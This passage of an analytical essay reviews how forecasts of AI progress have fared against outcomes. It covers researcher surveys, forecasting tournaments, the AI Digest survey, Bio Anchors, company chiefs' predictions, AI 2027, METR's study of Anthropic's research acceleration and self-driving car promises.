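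He suspects that many respondents chose a distance that sounded reasonable. They might give six years for a task that seems hard but not hopeless, regardless of when they are asked. If AI then does the task in 2023, the forecast from 2016 looks good and the one from 2022 looks bad, even though both groups reasoned in the same way. The medians in his tables fit this suspicion. In 2016, 15 of the 32 medians were exactly ten years away. In 2022, 16 were exactly five years away and another six exactly ten.

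Some of the shift to later dates was reasonable. Someone who had predicted 2020 for Angry Birds had to choose a later date in 2022 if AI still couldn't win. That cannot explain the shift for poker, where the median forecast moved from 2019 to 2027 after a program had already beaten leading professionals.

The researchers were also poor at judging which tasks would come first. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 group expected AI to reach the milestones and the actual order, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The group expected AI to reach the Angry Birds milestone first, but it still hadn't when ChatGPT met five milestones they had placed later. The correlation is rough, because half the median forecasts were tied at 2027 and AI had reached only about a third of the milestones. But a task's difficulty for machines often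 differs from its difficulty for people, and if researchers can barely rank the tasks, a panel with the right average date will still be years too early on some and years too late on others.

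## Forecasting tournaments with scored probabilities

In forecasting tournaments, participants give probabilities on questions with deadlines and written rules, and the organisers score those probabilities against the outcomes. This rewards accuracy, whereas the AI researchers who answered Grace and colleagues' surveys lost nothing if their predicted dates were wrong.

Organisers usually choose a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. The Brier score, for example, is a penalty of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*, her expected penalty is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on what she reports, and it is smallest when *p*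 = *q*. She therefore can't improve her expected score by exaggerating or playing down AI progress, whereas a pundit might gain an audience by doing either.

### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark carried $5,000 in prizes. MATH consists of competition maths problems to which the system must write its own answer. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. Of the other two benchmarks, one tested whether a system could recognise actions in videos, and the other whether it could classify images altered to fool it.

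The best MATH score at the start of the contest was 6.9%. Forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results fell in the far upper tails of the forecasts. Video recognition improved somewhat faster than expected, while resistance to altered images fell somewhat short of the forecast of 70.4%. The contest's first year therefore produced three upward surprises and one downward, and the two largest came from language models.

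The size of the MATH surprise was partly luck. Google's Minerva model set the record on the day of the deadline, and the previous best was about 7%. If Google had published a day later, the official result would have been below the 12.7% forecast and counted as a downward surprise. Results at yearly deadlines depend on when developers publish as well as on what their systems can do.

Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which made some surprises look more extreme than they were. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% interval without this limit. But he was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, to predict MATH scores for 2026 using software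 without the limit. The score AI reached in 2022 was already near the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

In 2021, Steinhardt was surprised that the forecasters expected AI to score above 50% on MATH by 2025. AI reached that score three years early. He suspects that most machine learning researchers would have predicted even slower progress than the forecasters did, but he had no recorded predictions from them to check.

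The errors were much smaller a year later. In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The best MATH score, 69.6%, landed at his 41st percentile and the best MMLU score at his 66th, so he slightly overestimated MATH and underestimated MMLU. The Metaculus crowd did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but were far too low on MMLU for the second year running. Their median MMLU forecast at one point was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing advances would give 74.2%.

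Two results are too few to establish that anyone had learned to forecast AI, but they suggest that a large upward surprise need not recur once people have taken it into account. Epoch AI likewise judged the median forecasts in a survey about 2025 to be mostly close, except on a cybersecurity benchmark, where they were 20 points too low. The contest rules also helped keep the 2023 errors small by barring calculators. Soon after the deadline, GPT-4 reached 84.3% on MATH by writing and running code, which would not have counted.

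### The Metaculus tournament and errors that cancelled out

Steinhardt's contest covered only benchmarks. The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament, which Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, also had questions about computing power, numbers of research papers, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. Across the 69 questions with clear answers, Prieto found no evidence that the crowd tended to overestimate or underestimate progress.

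He used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far the outcome percentiles depart from an even spread. If *G*(*u*) is the share of results that fell at or below point *u* in the forecasters' distribution, where *u* runs from 0 to 1, the test looks for the largest gap between *G*(*u*) and *u*:

*D* = max |*G*(*u*) − *u*|

With 69 independent questions, the test rejects an even spread at the usual 5% level only if *D* exceeds about 0.16. If 60% of the results had landed above the median and were otherwise evenly spread, the largest gap would have been only 0.10, and the test would probably not have detected the lean. Prieto's result therefore rules out a strong overall bias but not a modest one.

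The result also depends on the mix of questions. When Prieto separated the four kinds of question, he found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers. They also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but chance could explain that error. The errors cancelled out when he pooled the questions. With more benchmark questions, the tournament might have shown an upward lean overall, even if the forecasters had been just as accurate on each kind.

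This is the strongest evidence from any tournament against the idea that AI surprises run in one direction. It is consistent with AI doing better than expected on tests while its wider effects lag behind, but Prieto has doubts about that interpretation. The questions about total computing power concerned the world's top 500 supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations, and some of the fastest lacked the graphics processors that AI relies on. The number of papers posted over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on how fast a field is growing. A shortfall on either measure is therefore weak evidence of what AI systems could do. Most of the questions also closed before ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out or very soon afterwards.

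The downward errors were large. When a forecast was too optimistic, the result fell below the forecast's 10th percentile more than half the time. With well-calibrated forecasts, only a fifth of the results below the median should fall that low.

The crowd was not especially good at these questions. Prieto used a logarithmic score, which is higher when a forecast puts more probability near the true value. Spreading probability evenly over the whole allowed range scores zero. The crowd averaged 0.701 in the tournament, compared with 2.17 on all Metaculus questions with numerical answers, and about 30% of its forecasts did no better than the even spread. AI may be harder to predict than other subjects, or forecasters may have put less effort into these questions. Prieto found no sign that forecasts made about two years ahead were worse than those made less than a year ahead. In an earlier Metaculus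 series with 34 answered questions, he again found no evidence of bias.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. It rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that improved other people's forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probabilities each group assigned to results that AI later achieved, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

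| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the benchmark figures are the probabilities forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the actual one, unbiased forecasters should average about 50% over many such questions. The experts' average of about 25% puts the results around their 75th percentile, only a moderate surprise. The results were around the superforecasters' 90th percentile. The four outcomes are far from independent, since they all reflect the same general improvement in language models.

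The questions about MATH and MMLU are fairer evidence than the Olympiad question, although the Olympiad figures are more striking. The benchmark questions were about the best score in 2024, so they would have had an answer even if progress had been slow. The Olympiad question could have an answer by mid-2025 only if AI won early.

Some of the superforecasters' error came from not knowing what AI could already do. In the first stage, around July 2022, their 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score was 55%, although Minerva had just reached 50.3%. They raised their forecasts by the final stage, but not by enough.

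The same participants overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 600,000, but the actual amount was 10,000. General pessimism about technology therefore doesn't explain their low forecasts for AI. One possible explanation is that the cost of hydrogen and the amount of carbon captured depend on companies building plants, while one good model is enough to set a benchmark record. That would also fit the Metaculus results, where forecasts were too low on benchmarks and too high on most other things.

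Over all 38 questions, individual participants did no better than two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple algorithms do well on both. We can therefore learn little from this comparison about AI benchmarks, where assuming no change would have done very badly.

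Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, despite the gap between them on AI. Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100, so being right about fast progress on MATH was no reason to trust someone more on whether AI would be dangerous.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute now surveys a standing panel every month to track what experts, superforecasters and the public believe about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The second round drew 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, according to the panel's *Wave 2* (2025). The experts included computer scientists, economists, people from industry and researchers at policy institutes.

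In November and December 2025, the panel predicted the best score AI models would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that the question must now resolve at 33% or higher, even if models do worse on later sets.

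That looks like an upward surprise of about five years, but a reader of the institute's report pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five. The best four models before it had each solved one, and together they had solved three different ones. If the 15 problems were a random sample of similar problems, a 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's true success rate would run from roughly 15% to 58%. Even the bottom of that range is slightly above the experts' median for 2026, so the surprise still seems to be upward, but its size is very uncertain. The question also counts the best result on any problem set, and because each set has so few problems, some of the best results will be lucky.

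The panel's forecasts of time horizons have been closer so far. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures it mainly on software tasks. In April and May 2026, the panel predicted the longest horizon any model would reach by the end of the year at an 80% success rate. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, while the survey was still running, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

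On that date AI had passed the public's median and was 18 minutes short of the experts', with more than seven months left. The question is about the longest horizon, so the answer can't fall unless METR revises its measurements. The experts' median can therefore be at most 18 minutes too high, but there is no limit on how far it could be too low.

Panel members have also raised their expectations of AI's importance, on average. The institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale that ranks technologies, and asked them again about nine months later. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters moved further, as one would expect if they had underestimated AI more. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared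 several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and also found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most, while AI experts had been closer. Individual forecasts on the panel moved in both directions, with about 15% of members raising theirs by more than a point and 11% lowering theirs by more than a point.

Some of the panel's questions will never produce a clear capability surprise. One, for example, is when more than half the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists, so the answer depends on what the members come to believe. Questions like this are easy to misreport, and the Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP* after readers found an error in how it had framed one result.

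Other questions leave room for argument about what counts. In 2025 the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2027. Members with high forecasts tended to count any meaningful help to a human mathematician, while those with low forecasts wanted a contribution that people probably couldn't have made without AI, so two people who agreed about what AI would do could still give very different probabilities.

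### Forecasts that are too narrow

In late 2024, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, from laundry robots to the value of AI companies. For each quantity, readers gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. Before any of the answers were known, *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) showed that these ranges were too narrow.

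One question asked what share of the other contestants the best AI system would beat in a major programming contest. Readers gave ranges they claimed to be 90% sure of, though anyone who had no idea could have answered "between 0% and 100%". The ranges were so narrow, and so different from one another, that no single answer lies inside more than half of them. At least half of the readers will therefore be wrong, whatever happens by 2027. Carlini found the same overconfidence on all the questions, both among people who expect AI to put everyone out of work and among people who think language models will never be useful.

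His readers volunteered and had no money at stake, so they may be more overconfident than tournament forecasters. But the quiz helps explain why both camps can report so many large surprises, since ordinary forecasting errors will often fall outside ranges that are too narrow.

### Forecasts about biological weapons

The Forecasting Research Institute has also asked forecasters whether AI could help people make biological weapons. The first of two studies produced a large upward surprise. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters. They predicted when AI would match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model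 had done it by April 2025.

In the second study, 77 forecasters predicted the results of a randomised trial in which novices attempted three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some novices could use only the internet, and others could also use language models. The median forecaster expected 27% of those with language models to complete all three tasks, but 5.2% did. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that most respondents found the models less useful than they had expected.

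Part of that error had nothing to do with AI. The forecasters expected 12% of the novices without language models to succeed, but only 6.6% did. The virologists, who made the worst predictions of any group, expected success rates of 30% without language models and 40% with them, so they mainly overestimated how well novices can do laboratory work. The superforecasters expected 8% and 16%. They were almost right about the novices without models, but they expected models to double the success rate, and the group with models did slightly worse.

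The trial had 153 participants, so these percentages probably represent four or five people in each group, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The forecaster rankings are also uncertain, because only 17 of the forecasters were virologists. Even so, 5.2% is far below 27%, and the median forecast for a repeat of the trial with 2026 models fell to 7% after people saw the result.

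These two studies concern similar skills, but one tested whether a model could answer questions and the other tested whether a model could help a person do the work. Nearly all the AI questions that tournaments have scored are about the first kind of test. Those questions are easy to settle because anyone can run the next model on the same problems, whereas this trial needed a laboratory and eight weeks of people's time. The tournaments are therefore good evidence that forecasters, especially superforecasters, have tended to underestimate AI on well-defined tests since 2021. They can't show whether people also underestimate how useful AI is, and the one clear result on that question suggests they overestimate it.

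The difference affects estimates of danger. In the first study, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and said it would be 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on the test. AI had already matched them when Parry and colleagues ran their first survey, yet the median forecaster in that survey still gave 0.3% for a similar outbreak in 2028. The two groups were different, so this doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind, but it suggests that people find a test score more alarming when they imagine it than after a model has achieved it. After learning how the novices had done, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their risk estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

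## How forecasters who expected fast progress have done

Several groups of forecasters who expected rapid progress have published numerical forecasts since 2020. AI has fallen short of some of these forecasts and exceeded others.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast several measures of AI progress for the end of 2025. It recruited its 421 respondents mainly through X and its newsletter. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, 17 years earlier than the date AI researchers gave in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. The table shows the median forecasts and the results, as Epoch AI reports them.

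| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning engineering; a strong human solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
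| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and the SWE-bench forecast was seven points too high. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the recorded result was 66.3%, but the forecast was almost 13 points below the corrected result.

While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to about 72%. Of the 413 forecasters on the leaderboard, 275 answered after the announcement, according to Eli Lifland in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Predicting 40% on FrontierMath was much less daring for them than for those who had answered earlier.

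The Cybench forecasts were wrong partly because many respondents thought developers would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking benchmark for fear of attracting scrutiny. Others said the benchmark was hard but did not extrapolate from the existing trend in its scores.

The revenue forecasts were too low partly because the survey's starting figure included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 instead of December. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, still far below the result. Even people who expected human-level AI within a few years underestimated how much customers would spend on AI in the next year.

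Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", which it did. However, that rating is the company's judgement rather than a measurement. In the randomised trial whose results Parry and colleagues asked people to predict, language models gave novices no clear benefit in the laboratory.

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate overall as those who expected it later.

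Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, was the third most accurate respondent. In a review of her own forecasts, she found that she had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, whereas the median respondent had mostly underestimated benchmark results. She had also underestimated revenue, predicting about $17 billion, a little over half the actual figure. She notes that her errors reverse the conventional wisdom that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate practical use.

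### Why Bio Anchors was apparently too late

Cotra is best known for a 2020 report, usually called Bio Anchors, that forecast when artificial general intelligence would arrive. She made several guesses at how much computation it would take to train such a system, for example by comparison with the human brain, and took a weighted average. She then estimated how quickly "effective compute" would grow. This is the amount of computation available for training, adjusted for how efficiently developers can use it. If training requires *R* times the effective compute available today, and effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, the wait in years is

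*t* = ln *R* / ln *g*

The result was a date in the 2050s. It is too early to know whether that date is wrong, but *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that it is no longer plausible, although most of the reasoning behind it has held up. Progress since 2020 has come largely from more computation, and Cotra's forecasts of spending and the falling price of computation were close.

Her large error was in algorithmic progress, the improvement in what developers can get from the same hardware. She assumed efficiency would grow by about 30% a year, but later data suggest about 200%, a tripling. If computation grows by a factor of 3.6 each year, *g* is about 4.7 with 30% algorithmic progress and about 10.8 with tripling. A millionfold gap would then close in about nine years in the first case and just under six in the second.

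Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of nearly 70% a year. She assumed slower progress because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a general system that nobody has built. Later research suggested that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like image recognition, because the easy ones have fewer improvements left to find. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

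### Forecasts by company chiefs

The people who run AI companies have access to unreleased models, but they also have reasons to sound optimistic. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. He didn't say whose code he meant, so the test most favorable to him is the share at his own company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts that share at over 80% of merged code in May 2026, eight months after his six-month deadline for 90%. Benzinga (2026) reports that in August Anthropic still described the share only as a "large majority".

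The 90% forecast therefore probably failed even at Anthropic, and it almost certainly failed for the industry. Amodei's twelve-month forecast is harder to fault, because he said only that it might happen. Anyone who believed him would still have found the rise in AI-written code a downward surprise. But Anthropic says AI wrote a share of its code in the low single digits before February 2025, so the rise was an upward surprise for anyone who expected that share to still be small a year later.

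Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said in April 2024 that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive the next year, or within two years. He did not specify how to test whether AI had reached that level, but in November 2026 even forecasters who expect very fast progress thought such systems were still to come, so on any ordinary reading this was a downward surprise.

OpenAI's Sam Altman did better with a more modest target. In October 2025 he set a goal of having an automated research "intern" by September 2026, and OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had one. But OpenAI chose the definition and measured the result itself, and unlike an outside forecaster, a company can direct its own work towards a target. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's next target, for March 2028, is an AI system that can carry out research itself.

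### AI 2027 falls behind its scenario

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI fully automates coding in early 2027. An "intelligence explosion" follows later that year as AI systems take over improving AI. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo thought 2027 was the most likely year for the explosion, but his median had already moved to 2028. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year usually comes before the median, so a scenario set in that year will usually prove too early even if the forecaster's probabilities are sound.

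The scenario made enough numerical predictions to be graded. One way to do this is to divide the actual progress on a measure by the progress predicted for the same period. A comment in a forum thread started by tdko gives figures for SWE-bench from mid-2025. The best score was about 64% when the scenario came out. The scenario predicted 85% by then, but the actual score was 75%. Progress on this benchmark was therefore about 11 percentage points instead of 21, or about 52% of the predicted pace.

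When the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025, it estimated that overall progress on the quantitative ones was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and it later revised that figure upward. At a steady 65%, a year of the scenario would take about 18 months. According to tportal's *AI bi mogao biti 'posljednja tehnologija koju će čovječanstvo izgraditi'*, Kokotajlo acknowledged around the end of 2025 that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and gave a new rough estimate of around 2030.

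Progress that year was thus slower than Kokotajlo's group had expected, though faster than most other forecasters had expected. The group's members also did well in the AI Digest survey, where Kokotajlo came 41st and two colleagues came 10th and 16th. Their worst errors relative to other respondents were overestimates of scores on RE-Bench and SWE-bench.

### METR's study of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation into whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Four METR researchers examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and the team held about 15 interviews with key staff. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. According to the main result, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since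 October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. It guessed that the use of AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If that share applies to Anthropic's speedup to 1.9 times its earlier rate, Anthropic would have reached only about 1.2 times that rate without AI.

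Staff told METR that AI was mostly assisting them and wasn't yet doing research by itself. In informal polls, they estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these estimates very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

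Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI risk researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR now thinks 1.3 times is the low end of the plausible range, and Greenblatt has said that he was seriously wrong.

At least one person at METR had recorded a higher estimate beforehand. Anthropic had reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) used this figure to argue in July that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output there, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before. He noted that colleagues disagreed. His estimate was for individual researchers, so it could have been right even if the company's overall progress had sped up much less.

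In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. In August, Anthropic said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*), which is consistent with that claim, but concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration overall (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed that threshold.

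Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including much of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing the details would help competitors go faster. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic offered one of the study's co-authors a job during the project, which the co-author declined. It also reports that critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR takes no payment from AI companies. Its judgement deserves some weight, but readers can't tell how much the removed evidence should add to the public figures.

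Those figures have several possible explanations. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for this, he says, reduces the speed-up to about 1.4. Buck Shlegeris, another AI risk researcher, replies that METR relied mainly on the redacted evidence. The earlier rate may also have been unusually low, and Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when compared with its rivals' models, so some of it could be Anthropic catching up. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result when he tested it with public data, but the test convinced him.

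METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but a company can increase other inputs too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in money and other resources but don't settle how much was due to AI. In research published later in November, OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a similar measure.

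All these estimates depend on tasks that are easy to grade. Naam argues that AI does far worse on the messier work inside OpenAI and Google. METR accepts that its index may exaggerate the real improvement. The study is therefore reasonably good evidence that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose faster than most observers expected, but weaker evidence that the company's research as a whole has doubled in speed.

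The study nevertheless changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts again. Its members calculated that if METR's estimate is correct, AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Mowshowitz reports that Kokotajlo had given acceleration like this about a 4% chance. Lifland's median date for an AI system that can do all parts of AI research moved from about 2030 to 2027.

This does not change the group's grade for 2025, which covered different quantities. A scenario can overestimate progress on benchmarks while underestimating how much AI speeds up research. The new dates are also only forecasts, and the group had moved its dates in the opposite direction less than a year earlier. Mowshowitz, who was not surprised by METR's findings, still thinks the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 is below 50%.

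## Self-driving car timelines

Self-driving cars are probably the best-known case of developers expecting too much of AI. The table shows six promises that industry leaders made between 2015 and 2019. Three came from Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla. He made the first in an interview for Korosec's *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years* (2015), the second on a press call reported in Business Insider's *Elon Musk* (2016), and the third, about self-driving taxis (robotaxis), at an investor event described in Dennin's *Tesla Autonomy Day*. Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project (now Waymo), ended his talk *How a driverless car sees the road* with a promise about his 11-year-old son. John Zimmer, co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, made one prediction in an essay, *Lyft Co-Founder*, and Fortune (2016) reported another.

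| Who and when | Promise | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urmson, 2015 | On his son getting a driving licence: "My team and I are committed to making sure that doesn't happen" | 2019 | Missed |
| Musk, December 2015 | "we will have complete autonomy in approximately two years" | End of 2017 | Missed |
| Zimmer, 2016 | "a fully autonomous fleet of cars will provide the majority of Lyft rides" | 2021 | Missed |
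| Zimmer, 2016 | Private car ownership will "all but end" in major US cities | 2025 | Missed |
| Musk, October 2016 | A demonstration of full autonomy "all the way from LA to New York" | End of 2017 | A Tesla owner's team did it in January 2026 |
| Musk, April 2019 | "next year for sure, we will have over a million robo taxis" | End of 2020 | Missed; Tesla's robotaxi service began in June 2025 |

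Lyft's partner in its planned network of driverless cars was General Motors (GM), which owned the self-driving company Cruise. GM intended to launch robotaxis in large cities in 2019, but that date also passed without a launch.

Musk's predicted date for self-driving moved back three years in a little over three years. In December 2015 he expected full self-driving around the end of 2017. By February 2019, according to Dennin's list of his forecasts, he expected drivers to be able to sleep at the wheel towards the end of 2020. Alexander suspected the same habit among the AI researchers who kept saying that a milestone was about five years away.

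Some of these promises were not ordinary forecasts. Urmson told Fortune (2015) that it was his "goal" for his son not to need a licence, and in his talk he said it was hard to predict when the technology would be ready. People can commit to a goal they expect to miss. Musk was selling cars, and buyers pay more for a car they expect to drive itself soon.

Most car executives were much more cautious, and thought a commercial self-driving car was a decade or more away, according to a 2015 Fortune article. They seem to have been right. Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Tesla had only just begun inviting selected customers to buy its Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. The executives' forecast is far less famous than Musk's, so a tally of well-known promises will overstate how wrong the industry was.

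In October 2016, Musk said that all the cars Tesla was then making were capable of "level 5" autonomy, meaning they could drive themselves without any human driver (Fehrenbacher 2016). Tesla has since told owners that even its HW3 computer, introduced in 2019, cannot support unsupervised driving, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026). Musk's claim was close to a false alarm, but it was also partly a forecast, because he was counting on software that Tesla had yet to write.

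### Why a good test ride proves little

Musk told Korosec that "demoware is easy; production software is hard" in the same interview in which he promised autonomy in two years. They were discussing George Hotz, a hacker who had built a self-driving car in his garage in about a month. Hotz had offered to bet that his system could keep a car in its lane along the whole of one Californian motorway. Musk declined because he thought Hotz might manage that motorway, but not every road in all conditions.

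A test ride mostly shows how a car performs on average, whereas removing the driver requires failures to be very rare. Suppose a car needs human help once in 1,000 miles on average, at random. The chance of getting through a journey of *m* miles without help is then

*P* = e^(−*m*/1000)

At one failure per 1,000 miles, a car has about a 98% chance of completing a 20-mile test ride without a failure. A commuter who rode 20 miles every working day would typically go about ten weeks between failures, and might well conclude that the car was fully developed.

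Urmson estimated that human drivers in the US make a mistake that leads to an accident roughly once every 100,000 miles. If every failure by the car would cause a crash without help, it would crash 100 times as often as a person. If only one failure in ten would, it would still crash ten times as often. Urmson also estimated that a self-driving system makes about ten decisions a second, or 1,000 a mile, which comes to around 100 million decisions in the distance a person drives between accidents.

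Even a drive across the country is weak evidence of this kind of reliability. Hurd (2026) reports in *A Tesla Actually Drove Itself from Los Angeles to New York* that the car covered 3,081 miles in just over 58 hours with no intervention except when the owner, Alex Roy, accidentally touched the wheel. A car that needs help once every 1,000 miles on average would complete such a trip without help about one time in 22. Roy's team had been testing each new version of the software against Musk's promise, and this was the team's first success, so luck may have played a part.

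Tesla's *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026) describes another owner, David Moss, who drove from California to South Carolina without intervening, as part of a streak of over 12,000 miles. That streak is still less than an eighth of Urmson's figure for the distance between human accidents. Tesla also had many owners to choose from, so the longest streak among them is weak evidence of how the typical car performs.

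Proving that a car is safe takes much longer than showing that it can drive. To be 95% confident that a car crashes less than once in 100,000 miles, a company needs about 300,000 miles without a crash. It needs far more miles to show that rarer, more serious accidents are rare enough. According to Dennin, Tesla estimated in July 2016 that regulators worldwide would want about 6 billion miles of evidence, and its cars were then collecting just over 3 million miles a day. At that rate, collecting the evidence would have taken about five and a half years, although the fleet was growing.

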